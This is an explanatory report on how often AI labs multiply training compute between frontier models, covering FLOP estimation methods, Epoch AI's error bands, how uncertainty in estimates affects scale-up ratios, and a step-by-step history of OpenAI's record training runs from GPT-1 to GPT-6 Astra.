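# How often AI labs multiply training compute from one frontier model to the next, and what large jumps imply

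## What is training compute, and what counts as a jump?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is the usual measure of the size of a training effort. The largest known training run of 2026 took about three thousand times as many operations as the largest of 2020. Individual labs increase compute unevenly. A lab's next large model may use three times the compute of its last one, or a hundred times, and may come months or years later. These steps matter for forecasting AI because compute is the best available predictor of a model's broad abilities, according to Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks what goes into AI development.

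### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set these numbers by pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Software compares the predictions with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, using the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

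Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and fine-tuning, an order that *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes as standard. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. The model trains on text it has just written, rather than on a fixed collection of text as in the earlier stages.

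*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that labs trained language models mainly by pretraining from 2018 to 2023 and have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning. A recent model's training compute is therefore the sum of the compute used in each stage, and a figure for pretraining alone may be well below the total.

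### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. It is a count, like kilometres driven. Chip makers use a confusingly similar term, FLOP per second, for speed. Some older papers combine the two in the petaflop/s-day, the work that a machine doing 10 to the power 15 operations a second gets through in a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. (The notation 8.64e19 means 8.64 times 10 to the power 19.)

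Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the approximation that most researchers still use:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations because the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results inside the network.

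GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is a good worked example because its developers published the inputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives 3.14e23 FLOP. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a machine running at one petaflop per second would have needed ten years. The figure leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because attention typically takes less than a tenth of the total at these sizes.

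A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, recommends counting only those. Epoch also treats all number formats alike, so a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a more demanding high-precision one. Reinforcement learning fits the rule less neatly. By the same arithmetic, generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes six more, so the total depends on how many attempts a lab generates and discards. When a lab publishes neither parameter nor token counts, outsiders have to estimate the compute, sometimes with errors of tenfold or more.

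The figures above count raw operations. Effective compute multiplies that count by the savings from better algorithms and data since a reference date. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the raw compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The gain also varies with scale. In a comparison from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*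 (2025), a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3e16. Because this much uncertainty would obscure a tenfold jump, this report measures jumps in raw compute.

### Record runs and scale-up ratios

Training compute is the compute used in the final run that produced a model, excluding the experiments before it. By this measure, a new flagship model does not necessarily use more compute than the last one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* argues that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

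A record run is a training run that uses more compute than any earlier run by the same lab. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from a record run, unlike GPT-5. OpenAI called the Astra run its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The scale-up ratio is the training compute of a record run divided by that of the lab's previous record run. A ratio of ten is one order of magnitude, and a ratio of one hundred is two.

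The size of a jump depends heavily on the choice of earlier run. Epoch AI lists GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of February 2019, at 1.9e21 FLOP, and GPT-3 used about 165 times as much. But in December 2019 OpenAI had also published OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Epoch lists that system at 6.7e22 FLOP, and GPT-3 used less than five times as much. Both ratios are correct, but the larger one shows how far OpenAI scaled up its language models, while the smaller one shows how far it had to extend its ability to run large training jobs.

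### How fast compute ordinarily grows

Whether a tenfold increase in training compute counts as a jump depends on whether it took five months or three years, so judging it requires a normal growth rate for comparison. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. This amounts to a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's database counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

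Training compute has grown a little more slowly across the broader class of notable models, such as those that set a new state of the art or were widely used. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database in December 2026, gives a rate of about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and many of those without one are among the newest leading models.

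These rates are slopes of lines fitted to many training runs, and the largest run at a given date may not follow them. In 2024 Epoch AI tested its rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Fourfold annual growth predicted a largest run of 1e25 FLOP, and fivefold growth predicted 3e25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was 2e25, between the two. The same extrapolation is less accurate now. Fivefold growth from GPT-3 would have reached nearly 8e27 FLOP by September 2026, about eight times Our World in Data's estimate of 9.4e26 for Astra, the largest run with an estimate. The record grew about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra.

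Part of the gap comes from starting at GPT-3, which had nearly three times the compute of any earlier model in Epoch's table. Starting from such a high outlier makes later growth look too slow. Some of the models without compute figures may also have been larger runs. Still, fivefold growth a year describes frontier models as a group better than it describes the largest model at any given time.

### Excess growth

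With a normal rate in hand, one can convert a jump into time. If compute ordinarily multiplies by a factor *g* each year, it takes ln(*R*) / ln(*g*) years to multiply by *R*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the time that really passed between the two runs leaves the excess growth:

excess growth = ln(scale-up ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor) − years elapsed

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold jump equals about 1.4 years of ordinary growth (ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30 / 1.61), and a hundredfold jump equals about 2.9 years. A lab that makes a tenfold jump six months after its last record run has moved 0.9 years ahead of the trend. A lab that takes two years to make the same jump has fallen 0.6 years behind, even though the run is its largest yet.

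The idea has a precedent in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in technologies from ship sizes to explosives. Its worked example is a measure that had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years. That is a hundred years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts classed discontinuities of at least ten years as moderate and those of at least a hundred as large. These thresholds are too high to be useful for training compute. At the ordinary pace of fivefold growth a year, ten years of progress multiplies compute by nearly ten million, and no plausible step by an established lab would be that big. Even a one-year excess is substantial for compute.

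The number of years of growth a jump represents depends moderately on the assumed growth rate. A hundredfold jump equals 3.3 years of growth at fourfold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold. The choice of rate matters more for early jumps, because language models were then catching up with the rest of AI. Epoch found that the training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with growth at the frontier slowing around mid-2020. At that 9.5-fold rate, a hundredfold jump equals only about two years of growth. Errors in the compute figures also affect the result. If the compute ratio is wrong by a factor of three, the excess growth, calculated at fivefold a year, is wrong by about eight months.

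A lab's jumps are better judged against an outside growth rate than against the lab's own average, because that average already includes the jumps. If the average is taken from the lab's first record run to its last, the excess growth of all the steps adds up to exactly zero, however uneven the steps were. An outside rate also shows whether the lab gained on the field or fell behind it. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch estimated the labs' own averages at fivefold a year for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold for Meta, with an interval for OpenAI of threefold to tenfold.

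The elapsed time between models is also imprecise. Epoch dates a model by its public release, since outsiders often do not know when training began, so a delayed release makes one step look slower and the next one faster. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch's director agreed that a company could shift its point on the graph just by announcing a month earlier or later. He also said that labs' internal models might be two or even four times larger than the public ones.

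### How uneven labs make a smooth curve

The industry trend follows the largest training runs by anyone, and the steps within one lab can look quite different. The table shows the size of each new record run at three invented labs, in arbitrary units. An empty cell means the lab released nothing larger that year.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Largest run by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0.5 | 1 |
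| 1 | | 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | | | 125 |
| 4 | | 625 | | 625 |
| 5 | | | 3,125 | 3,125 |

The last column rises exactly fivefold every year, but no single lab in the table grows that steadily. Lab A's compute grows fourfold in two years and then 31-fold in one, so its excess growth is about minus 1.1 years and then plus 1.1. Lab B makes a single 125-fold jump over three years, so its excess growth is zero. The last column is smooth because it records the largest run at any lab, and when one lab pauses, another takes the lead. Three labs that each grew fivefold every year could produce the same column, so you can't tell from the industry curve alone how any one lab's compute grows.

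The real record has changed hands in much this way. On Epoch's estimates, it passed from OpenAI's GPT-3 to the Israeli company AI21 Labs in August 2021, to Google a month later, back to OpenAI with GPT-4 in March 2023, to Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December, and to Elon Musk's xAI with Grok 3 in February 2025. OpenAI has since retaken it with Astra. The industry record rose unevenly, but no single step after GPT-3 reached tenfold. The largest was GPT-4's, at nearly eightfold. Steps between one lab's own models can be larger. Grok 3 used about seven times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the previous industry record, but about twelve times that of xAI's own Grok-2, released six months earlier.

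## How accurately can outsiders measure a jump?

Grok 3's twelvefold increase in training compute over Grok-2 is one estimate divided by another, so it is subject to the errors in both. The size of those errors depends mostly on how much the developer published. Epoch AI estimates compute using several methods, and has to rely on less accurate ones when fewer details are public.

### From published figures to guesswork

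When a developer states its training compute, Epoch records that number. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting six operations per parameter per training token, but many labs now publish neither the parameter count nor the token count.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. Epoch multiplies together the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI wrote that it trained a large version of its image generator ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch assumed that a big company in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 operations a second, and that utilization was 30%. That gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilization, and at 50% the estimate would have been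 1.35e22 FLOP.

Estimates based on hardware use and estimates based on model size and training data can agree closely when a developer publishes enough for both. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, Epoch AI gets 7.7e23 FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, and 8.4e23 FLOP, or 9% more, from 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens. But of the 3,731 models in Epoch's full database, only 23% have a chip count, 15% have a training time and 2% have a utilization figure, so most hardware estimates rely on an assumed utilization.

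Outsiders can also estimate training compute from a budget, although Epoch's guide doesn't list this as a separate method. If a lab spent $100 million on a run and paid $2 an hour for each H100, a more recent Nvidia chip, it would get 50 million chip-hours. At a peak of about 1e15 operations a second and 40% utilization, that comes to 7.2e25 FLOP. At $4 an hour, the same budget would buy half as much compute. It is even harder to know how much of a lab's spending went to the run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, this would buy about 7.2e27 FLOP, over seven times the estimate for Astra. But no lab puts its whole budget into one model, because it also has to serve customers and run experiments.

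As a last resort, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It checks the fit by leaving out some of the data and, where possible, combines the result with what it knows about the lab's hardware.

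Estimating a model's training compute by comparing its ability with that of reference models works only if it turns compute into ability about as efficiently as they do. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch used only reference models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, reference models one year out of date would make the estimate nearly three times too high. At Epoch's best guess of tenfold a year, it would be ten times too high. Such estimates also can't show that more compute produces more ability, because the method assumes it does, so Epoch advises researchers to leave them out of any such analysis.

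### Epoch's confidence bands

Epoch labels most of its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative". A "confident" figure should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

Epoch still rates an estimate "confident" if only the utilization is assumed, because its plausible range is narrow. Other missing details can lower the rating to "likely". For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for a week on one V100 but did not give the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch uses "speculative" for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details, such as its estimate for GPT-4, where it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of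 GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP gives a range from 6.5e23, about twice GPT-3, to 6.2e26, about two thirds of Astra.

The labels are also coarse because each one describes the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size). A compute figure can therefore be more certain than its label suggests, but it usually isn't, because compute tends to be the least certain of the three.

### What the errors do to a ratio

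A scale-up ratio has an error from each of its two figures. Suppose these errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Dividing one figure by the other subtracts their logarithms, and the widths of the two intervals then combine like the sides of a right triangle:

width for the ratio = √(*a*² + *b*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the widths of the two bands, in orders of magnitude either way. A "confident" figure has a width of log₁₀ 3, or 0.477. Two of them have a combined width of √(0.477² + 0.477²) = 0.675, which is a factor of 10^0.675 = 4.7. This is less than 3 × 3 = 9 because a ninefold error would require both figures to be off by a factor of 3 in opposite directions. Two "likely" figures have a combined width of 1.41, which is a factor of 26.

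The table shows what then remains of a measured tenfold jump.

| Labels of the two figures | Ratio uncertain by a factor of | 90% interval for a measured tenfold jump | Chance that the jump was at least threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 4.7 | 2.1 to 47 | 90% |
| One confident, one likely | 13 | 0.8 to 130 | 78% |
| Both likely | 26 | 0.4 to 260 | 73% |
| Both speculative | 130 | 0.08 to 1,300 | 66% |

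If both compute figures are rated "confident", the lab almost certainly scaled up, but by anything from twofold to nearly fiftyfold. If both are rated "likely", the interval includes ratios below one, so the new run may have been smaller than the old one and set no record. Estimates of excess growth are similarly uncertain. At an ordinary growth rate of fivefold a year, the 4.7-fold error from two "confident" figures equals about one year of growth in either direction, and the 26-fold error from two "likely" figures equals about two.

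These intervals treat the two estimates as the only evidence. But we also know something about how much labs usually scale up, so the best estimate of an unusual jump is closer to the typical jump than the measurement is. Suppose a typical record run has four times the compute of the previous one, and nine in ten jumps are between 1 and 16 times. If two "confident" figures show a tenfold jump, the true jump is then most likely about sixfold. If two "likely" figures show it, the best guess is only about 4.6-fold. A count of measured tenfold jumps will therefore tend to be too high, because errors usually push more moderate jumps above the tenfold mark than they push large jumps below it.

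The errors in two estimates are often correlated, however, which can make their ratio much more accurate. If Epoch assumes 40% utilization for two runs and the lab achieved 30% both times, both figures are a third too high but their ratio is right. With a correlation ρ between the errors, the width becomes √(*a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*). At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio of two "confident" figures is uncertain by a factor of 3, no worse than either figure alone. At 0.8, the factor is 2 for two "confident" figures and about 4.3 for two "likely" ones.

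Errors in the two compute estimates cancel best when both models come from the same lab, one estimator used the same method for both, and the lab's practice changed little in between. They cancel poorly when one estimate comes from a paper and the other from benchmark scores, or when the lab has just moved to new chips or better algorithms, as labs often do when they make a large jump.

An error in one model's compute estimate also distorts the ratios on either side of it. If the estimate for the second of three models is double the true value, the jump to that model looks twice its true size and the next jump looks half its true size. The total increase from the first model to the third is unaffected. An enormous apparent jump followed by almost none may therefore be the result of a single bad estimate.

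### Runs that nobody can see

Measuring a jump requires compute estimates for both models, but about half of Epoch's notable models have none. If a lab scales up threefold and then fourfold, and the middle run has no estimate, the record shows a single twelvefold jump. If the latest runs have no estimates, the lab's compute appears to have stopped growing. Our World in Data reports that the seven largest models with an estimate all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may be absent because its runs are smaller or because nobody has a usable estimate for them.

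Labs also train models that they don't release. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures that included three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November and an internal OpenAI model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Neither company disclosed the compute used to train these models. Abandoned runs are even harder to trace. If a lab tried a run at five times its previous scale, abandoned it, and later released a model at ten times that previous scale, outsiders would see a single tenfold jump instead of a fivefold step followed by a twofold one.

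### What counts as one run

Even complete records would leave some ratios unclear, because several releases can share one pretrained model. The report by 机器之心 gives practically identical pretraining losses (the average error in predicting unseen text) for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, and again for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A shared base with different later training would explain both cases, though the matching losses don't prove it. Someone who estimated each release's compute separately could mistake estimation error for a jump.

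A lab can also keep pretraining a model after its first release. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind frontier models, argues that both OpenAI and Anthropic are probably doing this. For example, a lab might release a model after 5e25 FLOP, train it for another 3e25 and release it again, then add 4e25 for a third version. The totals are 5e25, 8e25 and 1.2e26, so each later version is a record run with about 1.5 times the compute of the one before. Counting only the added compute would make both later versions look like smaller runs than the original.

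Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A count of the operations used to train the smaller model leaves out the compute the lab used to train the larger one.

Switching to lower-precision arithmetic can produce a jump in measured compute, because chips do 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones and Epoch doesn't adjust for number format. Nesov notes that 8-bit operations are usually twice as fast, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A lab that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same Rubin machines, with the same utilization, could therefore record 4.4 times the FLOP in the same number of days. An outsider who guessed the wrong format would be off by the same factor.

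Reinforcement learning mostly biases estimates of a jump downward, because estimates based on parameters and pretraining tokens leave it out. If a lab used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the jump from an older model trained with hardly any reinforcement learning would look half as large as it was.

### A test case: Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wrote on X that "most of the Claude models we released this year" were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, some with far less, and that they included models that had advanced the frontier. The same day, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published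 an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which contains the same claim, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish and Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper that set out the six-operations rule, so they presumably know how to calculate training compute.

The statement covers only "most" of a year's releases, which can include many small models, although at least some of the models below 1e26 were frontier ones. It doesn't cover unreleased models. Nesov points out that it is consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the models below 1e26 probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. The limit seems to apply to all of training. backslashN, who started the discussion, reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement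 learning.

Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He assumed 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens for each, which comes to 3.0e26 FLOP by the six-operations rule. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, with 16-bit arithmetic and 25,000 H100s. By the same rule, that is 7.3e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old figure.

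Half of this correction comes from a lower estimate of the hardware, and the other half comes from the number format, since an H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones in the same time. Nesov also had to make his new guess fit Anthropic's profit margins on running the model for customers. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so to get the same margin he assumed that the chips work at perhaps 40% of their capacity, down from 60% or 70%. Like the old figure, the revised one is therefore a chain of plausible assumptions, this time fitted to a new constraint.

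A fourfold miss falls outside Epoch's "confident" band but well inside its "likely" one. That is respectable for a guess about a secretive company, although the true miss could be larger because the disclosure sets no lower limit. One person's guess about one family of models can't show whether Epoch's bands are the right width. The direction of the error is more informative, because McCandlish said publicly that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admitted that it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, anyone who infers compute from Claude's benchmark scores, using other labs' models as the reference, will overestimate it.

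The correction changed Nesov's ratios much less than his totals. He had expected a 2027 frontier model to use 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and he now expects Anthropic's next model larger than Fable to use about 1.5e27 in 16-bit. The increase from Opus 4 is still about twentyfold, as it was on his old figures, because he had made similar assumptions about both models and corrected them together.

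This cancellation fails when only one of the two figures changes. Nesov uses 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. That would be no increase over his old figure for Opus 4, but four times his new one. The disclosure alone allows a wider range. If an Opus 4 model used between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, a successor trained with 3e26 FLOP used 3 to 30 times as much.

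## How much did each record model at OpenAI scale up?

OpenAI published the parameter and token counts for GPT-3 but has kept the size of its later models secret, so estimates for those models rely on leaks, satellite images and remarks to reporters. On the best available figures, the training compute for OpenAI's early language models grew roughly 20- to 170-fold at each step, and no step since GPT-4 has been much more than tenfold.

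| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 2e19 or 8.3e19 | | | | |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.9e21 (10×) | 23 or 100 | 2 to 1,000 | 8 | +1.3 or +2.2 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1e23 (3×) | 165 | 13 to 2,100 | 15 | +1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 2.6e24 (10×) | 8 | 1 to 100 | 30 | −1.2 |
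| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1e25 (3×) | 8 | 1 to 100 | 3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.2e26 (3×) | 10 | 2 to 49 | 23 | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9.4e26 (3×, assumed) | 4.3 | 1 to 20 | 18 | −0.6 |

The error bands are judgements based on how much information is public, and they can differ from the labels in Epoch AI's database. For example, Epoch labels its GPT-4 figure "low-precision", but leaked hardware details suggest it is accurate within a factor of 3. No range goes below one, because each record model used more compute than the one before. Excess growth is measured against an assumed ordinary rate of fivefold a year.

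The table covers only language models. Including OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, would reduce GPT-3's step to less than fivefold.

### From eight GPUs to 25,000

GPT-1's training compute is uncertain. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the model trained for a month on eight GPUs, using 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3e19 FLOP. GPT-2 used about 23 times as much. But Epoch AI says OpenAI scaled up compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation, which would put GPT-1 near 2e19 FLOP. GPT-2's compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI published its parameter count (1.5 billion, 13 times GPT-1's) but not how long it trained.

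The increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came almost entirely from using a larger model. GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, had about 116 times as many parameters as GPT-2. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Epoch's figure for GPT-2 implies around 210 billion, counting repeats.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019. OpenAI didn't say how many chips it used. At 30% utilization, the run would have needed about 97,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips for a little over three months or 10,000 chips for ten days.

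The details of GPT-4's hardware come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12e14 operations a second, so 95 days at full speed would come to 6.4e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP therefore implies 33% utilization, which is normal for a large run. This supports the estimate less than an independent method would, because Epoch also used hardware and training time. If the leak is right, utilization of 30% to 50% gives a range of only 1.9e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP.

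GPT-4 took about 25 times as many chip-days to train as GPT-3, on chips 2.5 times as fast, which accounts for nearly all of the 67-fold increase in training compute. GPT-4 is rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed this, and the compute estimate doesn't depend on it.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, splits the 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 into two steps. The usual estimate of its training compute is about 2.6e24 FLOP, which makes each step about eightfold. OpenAI never published the inputs to this estimate, so the true split could be quite uneven. The total increase is better known, with a 90% range of 14-fold to 310-fold.

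The release dates also make the second of these steps look faster than it was. GPT-4 came out three months after ChatGPT, but Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it finished training around August 2022. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022, so the two runs ended roughly half a year apart. Using that gap lowers GPT-4's excess growth from 1.0 years to about 0.8.

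### Was GPT-4.5 a threefold or a tenfold step?

Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ by more than a factor of three. In a mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI gave it 6.4e25, only three times its figure for GPT-4. Epoch inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, for example, the method gave 4.6e24 when the true figure was 1.0e24.

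The hardware suggests a much larger run. To work out what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both ranges are 10th to 90th percentile). Epoch based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and thought the run probably lasted from May to September.

The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. Compared with the leaked figures for GPT-4, that is 2.5 times as many chips, each 3.2 times as fast, running for 1.3 times as long. Together, these give a 10.4-fold increase in training compute, to 2.2e26 FLOP, if utilization stayed the same. The increase would be fivefold at the low ends of both ranges and 22-fold at the high ends. The total could be up to twice as high if OpenAI did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic.

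The hardware estimate is more convincing. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run in Epoch's ranges, a total of only 6.4e25 FLOP would imply 21% utilization, which is unusually low. Epoch also said it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this model's compute. According to Epoch's list, GPT-4.1, a cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later, performed better.

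The same list would add GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as another record run between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. It puts GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, or 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. But this figure also comes from benchmark scores, and Epoch used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 in its spending analysis. The geometric midpoint of that range, 2.2e25, is almost the same as GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4o is about as likely as not to have set a record, and the table omits it.

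GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated 8% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and training in 2024. At Epoch's assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the midpoints imply a cost of about $390 million for the run. Epoch estimated OpenAI's total at $5 billion, although that figure relies on investor documents with projections for the last quarter.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI's training compute growth had already slowed by the time of GPT-4. The 165-fold increase to GPT-3 took 15 months, while the 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 33 months. The later increase works out to about 4.5-fold a year, close to the normal rate for the industry. Anyone who looked only at the version numbers could easily have missed the slowdown, because the jump to GPT-4 was still large.

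If OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of hundredfold jumps, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer. (Exactly a hundred times GPT-4 would be 2.1e27.) But Epoch thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5. An explanation therefore has to cover both why OpenAI didn't make another hundredfold jump and why it didn't even match its previous run.

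A shortage of chips explains why OpenAI did not follow GPT-4 with a hundredfold jump in training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Using a hundred times GPT-4's training compute in a similar time would have required about 800,000 H100s. He said that using around half of the company's GPUs for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He also thought the old pace was unsustainable. A hundredfold jump every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even one every three years requires it to grow nearly fivefold.

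However, OpenAI had enough chips to repeat a run the size of GPT-4.5, because it had already done one. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose a smaller model because reinforcement learning offered a better return. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch roughly estimates that developers using these methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

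Epoch illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model could perform equally well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, so GPT-5's actual saving could have been quite different.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which should have produced a better model still, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments and more high-quality tasks to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was itself an attempt at GPT-5.

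Serving cost probably mattered less. A smaller model is cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. Epoch mentions cost as a possible reason but says it isn't clear how much it mattered.

Some people instead blamed pretraining itself. In the autumn of 2024, news reports said that larger pretraining runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains, and many people found GPT-4.5, released a few months later, disappointing. You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had to rethink nearly every part of its training process for the model and came to see learning more from limited new data as the key to further progress. This is evidence that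 pretraining at this scale was difficult, but only weak evidence that it had stopped working, because a model with little reinforcement learning could easily do worse at coding than one with more.

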